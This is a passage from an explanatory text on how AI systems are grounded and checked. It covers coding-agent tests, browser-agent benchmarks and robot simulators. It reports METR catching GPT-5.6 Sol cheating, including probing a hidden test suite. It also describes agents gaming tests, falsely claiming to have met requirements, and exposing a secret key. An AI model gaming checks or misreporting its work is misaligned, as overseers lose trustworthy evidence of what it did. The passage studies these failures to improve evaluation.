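The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent program.

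Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model for work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR normally counts them as failures, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.

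Even the lowest figure is accurate only if METR found all the cheating. If METR missed some, it counted those attempts as successes, and the true figure under that rule would be lower.

### Do better checks help?

How much additional tests help depends on what they check. When Yu and colleagues added tests for lines that the initial tests had not run, the number of tasks with at least one wrong patch caught rose only from 190 to 198. Tests aimed at plausible wrong patches raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line and still pass if it doesn't check the result that the fault affects.

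Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, presumably because the agent could now see what was missing. On the C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. Extra tests can give an agent a reason to build the missing part, which helps only if the agent is already able to build it.

Even a very large test suite can miss a whole category of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, supervised by a person, wrote a 186,000-line C compiler and developed it against a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed all of them but scored 83.3% on SpecBench's hidden tests. Almost all its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The original collection contained only valid programs,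 so it could not have exposed these failures.

Property-based tests replace the list of examples with a rule that should hold for every input, and a program tries the rule on many random inputs. This avoids having to think of 1900 as a test case, but someone still has to think of the right rule. For example, two leap years never come in a row, and a year is a leap year exactly when the year 400 years later is one. The "divisible by 4" function satisfies both properties, however many years the program tries. A better property is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. The function gives 100, so it fails on the first attempt.

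A program can also satisfy a property without doing anything useful. Gabor and colleagues retell an old case in which GenProg, a system that repairs programs by simulated evolution, had to fix a list-sorting program. The check tested only whether the output was in order, so GenProg's program passed by returning an empty list. The check should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

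Hiding the tests prevents an agent from tailoring its program to them. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, hiding them cut the pass rate on impossible tasks to almost zero. But the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks, because they had lost the feedback that helped them find real bugs. Letting the agents read but not edit the tests restored most of that performance, though they could still game the tests in other ways.

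Hidden tests may also be less hidden than their authors believe. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol using its submissions to get information about a hidden test suite. And hiding a weak test doesn't make it stronger. SWE-bench hides its tests from the agents, but the patches that failed on numeric passwords still passed them.

A formal proof goes further than any test suite because it can cover every input. The programmer writes the requirement as a precise mathematical statement, and someone, possibly an agent, writes a proof that the program satisfies it. A proof checker such as Lean then verifies that every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. For the leap-year function, the statement could be

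for every year y, leap(y) is true if and only if 400 divides y, or 4 divides y and 100 does not.

No valid proof of this exists for the "divisible by 4" function, because 1900 is a counterexample. If the checker accepts a proof for another function, that function is right for every year the statement covers, including years nobody thought to test. The agent can write the proof however it likes, because a sound checker rejects any invalid argument.

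The checker confirms that the proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the user meant. If someone writes "leap(y) is true if and only if 4 divides y", the faulty function has a valid proof and the correct one doesn't. If the only requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list has a valid proof. A statement can also be true of every program if it applies only to inputs that can't exist, such as odd years divisible by 4.

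A person can check a one-line statement against what they want much more easily than they can review thousands of lines of code. For a large program, though, the statement may also be long, and it will contain assumptions about the world. The correct leap-year statement describes the Gregorian calendar, but in 1700 Scotland still used the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year. A family-history program with the proven function would reject a Scottish baptism dated 29 February 1700, while the "divisible by 4" function would accept it.

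## What does browser state tell an agent about what it has done?

A coding agent can run the program it has changed, but a browser agent usually works on a program that runs on somebody else's computer. When it clicks "Place order" in an online shop, the order goes to the shop's server, and the agent learns what happened only from what the server sends back to the browser. Browser state is everything the browser holds at a given moment, including the page's address, its text and buttons, and whatever the agent has typed. It is good evidence of what the shop is displaying, but the agent can be less sure from it what the shop has done with the order.

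### Three versions of a page

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to buy one ink cartridge. The browser turns the code for the shop's page into a tree of elements called the DOM (document object model). From the DOM it derives a shorter tree for screen readers, called the accessibility tree, which lists each element's role and name, such as "button, Place order". The agent may read either tree, a screenshot, or some combination. In OSWorld, a benchmark on a Linux desktop, agents get screenshots and optionally the accessibility tree, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026).

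| What the agent reads | What it contains | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| DOM | The page's elements, including hidden ones, with their text and links | How the page looks, such as a pop-up covering a button, and text inside images |
| Accessibility tree | The role, name and state of each element | Layout, colour, and the purpose of a button that nobody labelled |
| Screenshot | The visible part of the page | Anything further down, where links lead, and every later change |

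If an online shop marks a sold-out cartridge only by greying its picture, the screenshot shows this but the accessibility tree may not. A notice at the bottom of the page giving a six-week delivery time is in the DOM but outside the screenshot.

A screenshot can also be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab, describes a travel-booking task with a pop-up that keeps moving. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot, but the pop-up moves before the agent clicks.

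In 216 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Yuan and colleagues found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. This can save time, but the agent can also miss a warning that appears only on the page.

### From an instruction to a click

Slides from the software company ServiceNow (2024) show a simple way to turn an instruction into actions. The model receives the task (enter "Enola" in a text field and press Submit), the page's code, and a list of permitted commands. It replies with `fill('14', 'Enola')` and `click('15')`, where 14 and 15 identify elements in the code. The surrounding program finds those elements and runs the commands.

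An agent that works from screenshots has no such identifiers and must give coordinates instead, so it depends on GUI grounding. The ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark tests this on high-resolution screens of professional software. It uses still images, so it doesn't test whether a model detects what its click did.

Failures to notice feedback seem to be much more common. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and judged that the agent had really failed in 122 of them. Only nine of these failures came mainly from choosing the wrong control or position, while 36 came from repeating an action that had no effect. In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times, although the record shows that the page displayed "No Results" each time. These counts are approximate, because the two language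 models that first classified the runs agreed only moderately on the causes, and people settled the disagreements.

### One purchase, four states

After the agent clicks "Place order" for the ink, four things should be true. The table shows what an agent and a benchmark's checker can normally observe.

| State | Does the agent see it? | Does the checker see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The page displays "order placed" | Yes | Yes, if it reads the page or a screenshot |
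| The shop's database holds the order | Only indirectly, for example on an order-history page | Yes, if the researchers run the shop; normally not on a live site |
| The shop ships the cartridge | No, though it may later see a dispatch email | No, because a test shop ships nothing |
| The buyer gets a cartridge that fits | Only if the buyer reports it | No, though it can check for the right product number |

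Each state can hold without the one before or after it. The page may display "order placed" before the server saves the order, and the save may then fail. Or the server may save the order but the connection may drop before the confirmation page loads, and an agent that sees the error and tries again will buy two cartridges. An order can be in the database while the warehouse is empty. The shop can also ship exactly what the agent ordered, but the cartridge may be for a newer printer than the user's.

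The agent can reduce this uncertainty by opening the order history before it reports success or tries again. That page normally draws on the database, so it is better evidence than a confirmation message, and it would also show a duplicate order. Checking the printer's model number against the product page gives some evidence about fit. The agent can't learn from either check whether the warehouse has sent the parcel.

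Agents often stop too early. Yuan and colleagues describe an expenses task in which an agent read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the claim, but some fields could still be wrong and some documents missing. They found that agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

### How benchmarks check success

To check the ink purchase, a program could compare the order total the agent reports with a stored value, or query the shop's database for exactly one order with the right product and address. If the task included saving a receipt, the program could open the file. A person could also review the agent's actions and screenshots.

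Comparing answers works for questions but is weak evidence that an agent acted, since an agent can give the right total without placing an order. A database query can check whether the order exists, but it covers only the fields its author included. If the query ignores quantity, an agent that bought the wrong number of cartridges passes. A file check has the same limitation. A human reviewer can spot problems nobody anticipated, but a reviewer who sees only screenshots can't see the database any more than the agent could.

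Dong and colleagues found that 23 of their 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these the agent had succeeded, and in the other seven the task was broken.

| Benchmark | What the checker inspects | Failures reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 10 |
| WebArena | The answer, the page's address and its contents | 23 | 5 |
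| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 |
| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow's business software | 24 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | The answer, compared with a stored one | 23 | 5 |

WorkArena's checker was right about all 24 failures in the audit, which favours checking records directly, but the sample is small. A checker that was wrong about one failure in ten would still have an 8% chance of getting all 24 right. The audit also covers only failures, so it can't show how often these benchmarks accept bad work.

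WebArena has 812 tasks on websites that researchers run themselves. *WebArena Verified* reports an audit of all of them, which led to clearer instructions and better checks. The new checks reduced wrongly rejected work by about 11% for the one agent tested. One unclear instruction, described in ServiceNow's documentation, asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. Agents disagreed about what a full address includes, so the repaired task asks for the name, state and zip code in labelled fields. One agent's original answer, a long sentence about Buffalo's airport, also left out the airport at Niagara Falls, which the sample answer for the repaired task includes.

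Some of WebArena's original checks could also pass an agent that had failed. If the task was to reach a certain page, a check of the page's address would pass an agent that ran out of steps there without realising it had arrived. It would also pass an agent that misunderstood the task, searched that page for some value, and failed to find it. The new version requires the agent to state what kind of action it took and whether it succeeded.

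For tasks that change a site's data, the new version also examines the network traffic between the browser and the site. In the ink example, this would show whether the browser had sent an order to the server, which a message on the page can't establish by itself. It wouldn't show whether the order was saved in the database, since a server can receive an order and fail to save it.

OSWorld has had similar problems. Its developers spent over 400 hours on checks before releasing it in April 2024, but XLANG Lab still collected about 300 reported issues, which led to a major revision called OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed a later version and found serious errors in about 10% of its 361 tasks.

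Some of the checkers were too strict. One task was to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also required the pickup and return times to be noon. Other checkers were too lax. In a task where a spreadsheet's cells were too big, the checker accepted any reduction in zoom, so an agent could shrink the sheet to an unreadable 10% and pass. In another task, the stored answer was wrong (24.93, where Epoch AI calculated 25.27).

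In August 2026 the best result on OSWorld-Verified was 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using only screenshots, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Having errors in a tenth of the benchmark's tasks does not necessarily limit scores to 90%, because lax checkers raise scores and the developers have kept correcting tasks. A rise in the score can therefore come partly from changes to the benchmark.

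A high score also doesn't prove that an agent can use a graphical interface. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks needed only typed commands, and in another 30% an agent could replace much of the clicking with code.

### People grading agents on live websites

By early 2025, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source agent Browser Use both had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new set of 300 tasks across 136 live sites. Each task started on a given site, and they told the agents not to use Google Search. At least two people judged each run from the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots, and another person settled disagreements.

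Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%. Browser Use scored 30.0%, slightly below SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

The gap from 90% arose partly because WebVoyager's tasks were easier, and many didn't require using the website. Xue and colleagues built a basic agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. The earlier grading was also too generous. WebVoyager's automatic grader read the agent's final message, and agents sometimes claimed to have met requirements they hadn't. Xue and colleagues' own automatic grader ignored that message and matched human judgments about 85% of the time.

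These results show that a score near 90% on WebVoyager was a poor predictor of how well an agent would do on other sites. They don't separate the effect of harder tasks from that of stricter grading, so we can't tell from them how many of the earlier successes were false.

Most of Operator's mistakes (57.7%) involved filters and sorting, such as applying the wrong price range. A page of search results looks much the same whether or not the agent has set the right filter. To notice the mistake, the agent has to compare the filter with the user's request.

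*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later tested 12 language models on Online-Mind2Web, using two agent programs. SeeAct with GPT-5 scored highest, at 42.3%, and cost $171 to run. Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% and cost $1,577. Neither matched Operator's earlier score, but their agent programs differed from Operator's, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the underlying models had improved.

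### OSWorld 2.0 and partial credit

Success on short tasks doesn't carry over well to long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where people typically needed about two minutes per task. On OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, it completed only 20.6% of tasks. The newer benchmark's 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and many involve several applications and some of its 31 self-hosted websites.

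The checkers inspect the final state of these sites and files against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. They also allow partial credit. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas. If an agent earns a score s_i between 0 and 1 on task i, then over N tasks

partial score = 100 × Σ s_i / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s_i = 1) / N.

Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6% on the same runs. The tasks it completed contributed 20.6 points to the partial score, so it must have averaged about 43% on the rest.

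You can't convert between the partial and binary scores without knowing how the missed checkpoints are distributed across tasks. An agent that completes half its tasks and does nothing on the others scores 50% on both measures. One that gets 90% of the way through every task has a partial score of 90% and a binary score of 0%. In the ink purchase, an agent might earn most of the partial credit for finding the right cartridge and entering the address, even if it never places the order and the buyer gets no ink.

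The measures can also rank agents differently. With several actions allowed per step, Claude Opus 4.7 had a slightly lower partial score than GPT-5.5 (48.9% against 49.5%) but completed more tasks (18.2% against 13.0%).

Later models have done better. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 has the highest scores, 44.33% binary and 77.67% partial. Another entry for Opus 5 at the same effort setting scores 31.43% and 68.31%. The leaderboard doesn't explain the difference, but Steel.dev, which runs a separate leaderboard, warns that results mix the benchmark's June release with an August release that changed both tasks and grading.

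OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are probably partial scores, because Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.72% partial and only 27.34% binary. Someone who compared Astra's 72.6% with Opus 5's binary 44.33% would wrongly conclude that Astra was far ahead. Comparing it with Opus 5's partial score would also be unreliable because, according to Steel.dev, OpenAI used an "offline" subset, which has 82 of the 108 tasks.

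An agent can also get full marks and still do something else wrong. Yuan and colleagues describe how an agent could upload a software project as requested but expose a secret key stored in one of its files. They check for such side effects on some tasks and report them separately from the score.

### Replica sites and live sites

A replica shop lets the researchers see the database. They can start every agent with the same products and prices, let it place an order, inspect the result, and then restore the shop for the next run. They can also repeat the purchase many times without paying for real cartridges.

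Live sites make such repetition difficult. Xue and colleagues found that 47% of the 650 tasks they examined from an older benchmark had become invalid or had outdated reference solutions. All five wrong verdicts that Dong and colleagues found for AssistantBench came from broken tasks, with problems such as search engines that had stopped working and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to block automated visitors. *Emergence WebVoyager* also reports ambiguous tasks and inconsistent testing procedures in WebVoyager. Even OSWorld isn't fully isolated, as about 10% of the tasks Epoch AI reviewed depended on live web data. One OSWorld hotel search relied on the exact structure of a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign could make a correct search fail.

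Replicas avoid these problems by leaving out much of what happens on the web. When *WAREX* added some of it to three existing benchmarks, including network and server faults, site changes and malicious pop-ups, success rates fell significantly. Other people write the pages an agent reads, and they may mislead it by accident or on purpose. An agent tested only on replicas that leave this out has had little practice dealing with misleading pages.

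Live benchmarks also have gaps. Xue and colleagues excluded sites whose CAPTCHAs blocked agents, and AssistantBench includes only questions whose answers don't change over time. Frozen copies can still be hard for agents. On *WebArena-Pro*, which has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, the best agent succeeded 37.0% of the time.

Researchers can also make replicas change during a task. In some OSWorld 2.0 tasks, a new message arrives while the agent is working. One message changes the rules for a set of purchase orders after the agent has started on them, and a later one changes the budget. Because the researchers control when these messages arrive, they can check whether each agent revised its orders. A replica shop could send an email saying the ink was out of stock, and the checker could test whether the agent cancelled the order and chose another cartridge. Somebody would still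 have to buy that cartridge and try it in the printer to find out whether it fits.

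## What does training in a simulator ground a robot in?

Researchers build replicas for robots as well as for browser agents. A physics simulator computes how a robot and the objects around it move, so the robot's control program, or policy, can practise without breaking anything. A replica online shop runs much the same kind of software as a real one, but a simulator replaces metal, wood and rubber with equations. What the robot learns is useful only if those equations match the real robot and the room it will work in closely enough.

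### One step of a simulator

A simulator stores a state, which includes the position and velocity of every object and the angle of every robot joint. It moves time forward in steps of perhaps a few thousandths of a second:

1. The policy reads simulated sensor values and outputs a command, such as a torque for each motor.
2. The simulator adds up the forces on each object, including gravity and the push of the motors.
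3. It works out which objects are touching and adds contact forces. One stops the objects passing through each other, and another, friction, resists sliding.
4. It computes the next state from the total force F, the mass m and the length of the step Δt. In the simplest method, the new velocity is v + (F/m)Δt and the new position is x + vΔt.

A formula scores the results of the simulated robot's actions, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the policy. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips. Developers then copy the trained policy to a physical robot, where it reads real sensors and drives real motors. Unless they train it again, nothing that happens to the physical robot changes the policy's weights.

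### A tray that tilts too far

Suppose a robot has to tip some marbles off a tray into a bowl, while a wooden block stays on the tray. The marbles roll off faster if the tray is steeper. At a tilt of θ, gravity pulls the block down the slope with a force of mg sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction can resist with at most μmg cos θ, where μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of how well the two surfaces grip. The block slides when the pull exceeds this limit, which happens when

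tan θ > μ.

The developers set the friction coefficient to 0.5, so the simulated block starts to slide when the tray tilts past 26.6°. Training rewards speed and penalises dropping the block, and the policy learns to tilt the tray 25°. The real tray has a friction coefficient of 0.3, so the block starts to slide at 16.7°. The robot drops it on every attempt, although the trained policy never dropped it in the simulator.

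Aljalbout and colleagues separate two things that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, here an error of 0.2 in the friction coefficient. The performance gap, which many people call the sim-to-real gap, is the difference in how well one policy does in each:

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the average total reward of policy π. A policy that tilted the tray to only 10° would face the same friction error with no performance gap, because the block would stay on both trays. A simulator therefore doesn't have to be exact, provided that the policy's success doesn't depend on what it gets wrong.

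### Where simulators and robots differ

Friction is only one source of error.

| Source | A common simplification | What a real robot meets |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | A fixed coefficient | Friction that changes with speed, dirt and wear |
| Contact | Rigid objects with simplified shapes | Materials that bend, dent, stick and slip |
| Delay | Motors that respond instantly | Lag from motors, electronics and communication |
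| Sensors | Exact positions, or simple random noise | Errors that depend on light, surfaces and movement |

Any of these could make the robot drop the block even if the developers had the friction right. If the tray is turning at 60° per second and the motors respond 0.05 seconds late, a command to stop at 15° stops it at 18°. A motor's torque also falls as the battery's voltage drops, which simulators rarely include.

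*Closing the Reality Gap*, a 2026 study of robot hands, describes similar problems in moving a policy to hardware. The simulator supplied the exact position of the object in the hand, but the real system had to estimate it with cameras, despite calibration errors, changing light and fingers that blocked the view.

### Randomising the simulator or measuring the robot

Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's parameters during training, so that the policy can't rely on one set of values. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

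E[J(π, ξ)], averaged over ξ drawn from p(ξ),

where ξ is a list of parameters, such as friction, mass and delay, and p is a distribution that the developers choose. If they draw the tray's friction from between 0.2 and 0.6 and make a drop costly enough, the policy learns to keep the tilt under 11.3°, the angle at which the block slides on the most slippery simulated tray. The real tray, at 0.3, is then safe. But the marbles take about 47% longer to roll off than they would at 25°.

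The size of the penalty for dropping the block matters because the policy is trained to maximize its average reward. If the range of friction coefficients is sampled evenly, a tilt of 16.7° drops the block on a quarter of the simulated trays, and a tilt of 25° drops it on two thirds. With a mild penalty, the policy might do better on average with a tilt that causes some drops. The range is also the developers' guess. A wet tray with a friction coefficient of 0.15 would drop the block at 8.5°, but training on coefficients from 0.2 to 0.6 wouldn't penalize that tilt.

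System identification instead uses measurements to set the parameters. For example, someone can slowly tilt the real tray until the block moves at 16.7°, then set μ to tan 16.7°, or 0.3. A policy trained at this value can use a tilt of about 15° and lose less time.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did something similar for a robot arm. They replayed recorded commands in a simulator and compared the path of the simulated gripper with the real one. If x_i is the gripper's real position at moment i and x′_i its simulated position, the position error over T moments is

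(1/T) Σ |x_i − x′_i|.

They added a similar term for rotation and searched for the joint stiffness and damping that minimized the total. Before this adjustment, the simulated arm missed a drinks can when given the same commands that the real arm had used to pick it up. Afterwards, it grasped the can.

Developers can combine the two methods by measuring a friction coefficient of 0.3 and then training on values from 0.25 to 0.35. The tilt limit becomes 14.0°, which leaves some margin for a bad measurement or a tray that has worn smoother.

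### Policies that exploit the simulator

Randomising the friction doesn't fix an error in the simulator's equations, and training may reward a policy for finding one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who used simulated evolution, which copies and varies the best-scoring candidates. In one, physicists were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the program put every atom at the same point in space. After they corrected their model, the next results broke another physical law. In another anecdote, swimming creatures exploited errors in the simulator's numerical integration, the method that computes the next state.

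The simple method in step 4 shows how an integration error can add energy to a simulation. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the method multiplies the total energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. If ωΔt is 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step and by about 87% per bounce, whereas a real spring loses energy. A simulated creature could gain speed from this error by shaking a springy limb, and a score based on speed would favour that behaviour. Developers can reduce the error with shorter steps or a better method, though either usually takes more computation.

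Surprising results can also come from a flawed score. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated block creatures and scored them by their average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds. They became tall and rigid and simply fell over. A real tower would fall too, so the score would have rewarded the same behavior even in a perfect simulator.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) report in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that a policy OpenAI trained entirely in simulation could solve a Rubik's cube with a physical five-fingered hand. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, generated a range of environments that became harder as training went on. A policy gets little reward in such training from a trick that works at only one friction value, but it could still learn to exploit an error present in every version of the simulator.

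Akkaya and colleagues also found signs that policies with memory adapted to the situation while running. In the tray example, such a policy might tilt the tray slowly and level it off when the block starts to slide. Its weights would stay the same, but it would use run-time feedback from the real tray instead of relying on an average over simulated ones. Randomisation encourages this adaptation because no single angle is best for every tray.

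### Does a simulated score predict a real one?

Developers also use simulators to test policies trained on data from real robots, since hundreds of physical trials are slow and expensive. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for these tests. They put photographs of the real setting behind the simulated objects and matched the objects' colours and textures to real ones. They wanted the better policy to score higher both in simulation and on the real robot, though they didn't expect the success rates to be equal.

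They used two measures, Pearson's r and mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Pearson's r is 1 if simulated scores rise in a straight line with real ones and 0 if there is no linear relationship. MMRV measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time on the real robot and another 60%, but the simulator ranks the second one higher. The violation is 0.20 for both policies. MMRV is the average of each policy's worst violation, so lower is better.

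For six policies on a Google robot, the correlation (r) between success rates in SIMPLER and on the real robot averaged 0.924. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which is lower when the simulator ranks policies more accurately, averaged 0.056. Comparing the policies' commands with recorded demonstrations gave an r of only 0.308, so the simulator was a much better guide to real performance.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) found a weaker relationship between simulated and real results with newer policies. The researchers tested five vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The tests covered nine tabletop tasks and varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the instruction's wording and the objects. The researchers then compared results from the simulators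 with 1,115 real attempts.

| Simulator | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |

The robot and tasks differed from those in Li and colleagues' tests, which may explain much of SIMPLER's fall. The choice of policies probably mattered too. Li and colleagues included one policy from the very start of its training and another that had finished, which are easy to tell apart in a simulator. They warned that r can change drastically when policies perform similarly. In the 2026 comparison, each real success rate came from about 45 attempts, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With only five policies, a small chance error can change the ranking.

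The averages also combine very different results. VLA-Arena's scores correlated with the real scores at r = 0.987 when the researchers reworded the instructions, but at only 0.241 when they changed the scene's appearance. For SIMPLER, the correlations were 0.086 and 0.701 respectively. Developers may therefore need one simulator to test whether a policy can cope with new lighting and another to test whether it can cope with new wording.

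Fine-tuning policies on a few demonstrations in a simulator can make the simulator a better test of them. In REALM, this raised the average r from 0.785 to 0.878, even though some policies then did worse on particular tasks. Ten demonstrations per task worked best overall. With 20, the simulator was worse than with no fine-tuning at predicting which changes would hurt a policy most, perhaps because the policies had learned fixed movements.

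These correlations don't establish that a simulator is safe to train against. A simulator with the spring error might rank six ordinary policies correctly because none of them shakes the robot's arm to gain energy, but reinforcement learning in the same simulator could still produce a policy that exploits the error this way.

### Video models as simulators

Unlike a physics simulator, a model that predicts video doesn't need to be given the shape, mass and friction coefficient of each object. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned Google's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The fine-tuned model takes the current views from a robot's four cameras and a planned series of arm positions, and generates the views that should come next. The robot's policy uses these views to plan its next movements,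 and the loop continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy. In familiar scenes, the video model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. The researchers also edited the starting image to change the background, add a soft toy or introduce an unfamiliar object to pick up, and set up matching scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success under these changes had an r of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06.

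The videos also helped explain failures. When the researchers told the policy to put a pink brush in a bowl, it headed for a familiar banana.

Video models are particularly useful for situations that would be dangerous to stage. In one generated scene, the policy touched a person's hand after being told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors on it. The team reproduced both failures with props. This confirms that the predicted hazards were real, but it doesn't show how many others the video model missed.

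The generated world still has faults. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else, and contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate. The tray would also be difficult. Veo has no friction coefficient that a developer could set to 0.3, so it would have to predict the slide from the images and movements alone, and a slippery tray may look just like a rough one. Veo's mistakes come from gaps in its training footage, whereas a physics simulator's come from its equations and settings.

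### Learning from real attempts

A robot that practises with a real tray meets the right friction without anyone having to measure it. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used real practice to improve a VLA at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, started from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then repeated three steps:

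1. The robot attempts the task, and an expert sometimes takes over by remote control to correct it. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from these labels to predict how close the robot is to finishing successfully.
3. The training program uses these predictions to estimate whether each action helped, and tags it "positive" or "negative". The policy trains on both kinds, and at run time the developers give it the "positive" tag.

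The underlying reward is −1 for every step before the end, 0 for a successful finish and a large negative number for a failed one. This favours finishing quickly as well as successfully.

Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and mixed laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On an easier laundry task with T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice, with 300 attempts in each, raised hourly completions by 50% without any human corrections. These are the company's own measurements, but they are evidence that a few hundred real attempts can improve a policy that can already roughly do the task. An untrained policy might need millions, which is one reason developers still use simulators.

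### Does a robot need a body?

Lindes and Skiker hold that words need to connect to real sensory and motor experience, and Harnad asks for learning by sensorimotor trial and error. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, arguing that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They think even a model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels if it has the wrong training history.

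The tray example supports their second point. The robot has a body, and its camera captures the block sliding off. It still tilts the tray to 25° next time, because no score from the real tray is ever used to update its weights.

It is less clear whether a body is necessary. A person with a block and a protractor can measure the friction coefficient before the robot touches anything. Developers need data from the tray to keep the block on it, and the robot's body is one way to get that data. It is often the best way, because a real attempt includes the motor's actual lag and the shirt's actual stiffness, even if nobody thought to model them. A robot that relied on the protractor measurement would still fail Harnad's condition.

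A simulator records what people know about the world, because they use that knowledge to choose its equations and numbers. Training in one can therefore ground a robot in more than the equations, even before real data correct them. The error at 25° fits the opposing claim that the robot is grounded only in the equations, since the policy learned the consequences of a number in a program. But the rule that the block slides when tan θ exceeds μ is a good approximation for real trays, and only the value of μ was wrong. Some of the knowledge in a simulator is second-hand, as when Li and colleagues got the densities of common materials from Google searches or GPT-4.

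The Rubik's cube hand also counts against the strict form of the claim, because its policy handled a real cube without training on any real attempts, though real trials were still needed to find out that it worked. Real data also don't correct all of a simulator's errors at once. For example, measuring the friction of a dry tray leaves the simulator just as wrong about a wet one.

### What real trials leave to a proxy

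Practising on a real robot removes simulated physics from the loop, but it doesn't remove the checker.

| | Physics simulator | Video model | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines where the block goes | Equations and chosen parameters | Patterns learned from footage | The tray |
| A typical checker | A formula over exact positions | A person watching the video | A person labelling the attempt |
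| A possible error | The wrong friction | An object that appears from nowhere | A fault that the label ignores |

In Amin and colleagues' main espresso test, the robot succeeded if it completed every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as spilling the coffee. That definition doesn't mention taste, so a robot that packed the grounds badly and served a weak espresso on time would lose reward only if the raters counted this against it.

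The laundry results show how much can depend on the label. In one experiment, a T-shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and facing up, and the researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier policy get this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The same method would presumably have worked as well if the researchers had required the collar to face down.

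The value function adds another proxy, because its predictions determine which of the robot's own actions get a positive tag. If it has learned to predict that a shirt lying flat is nearly finished, a movement that tucks a crease underneath, where no camera can see it, might get a positive tag. A rater who picks up the shirt could find the crease and mark the attempt as a failure, but the value function would still have to detect the next hidden crease from the robot's camera images and joint positions. Expert corrections always get a positive tag, regardless of the value function's predictions, on the assumption that the expert's movements are good.

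## What does feedback from another model ground a system in?

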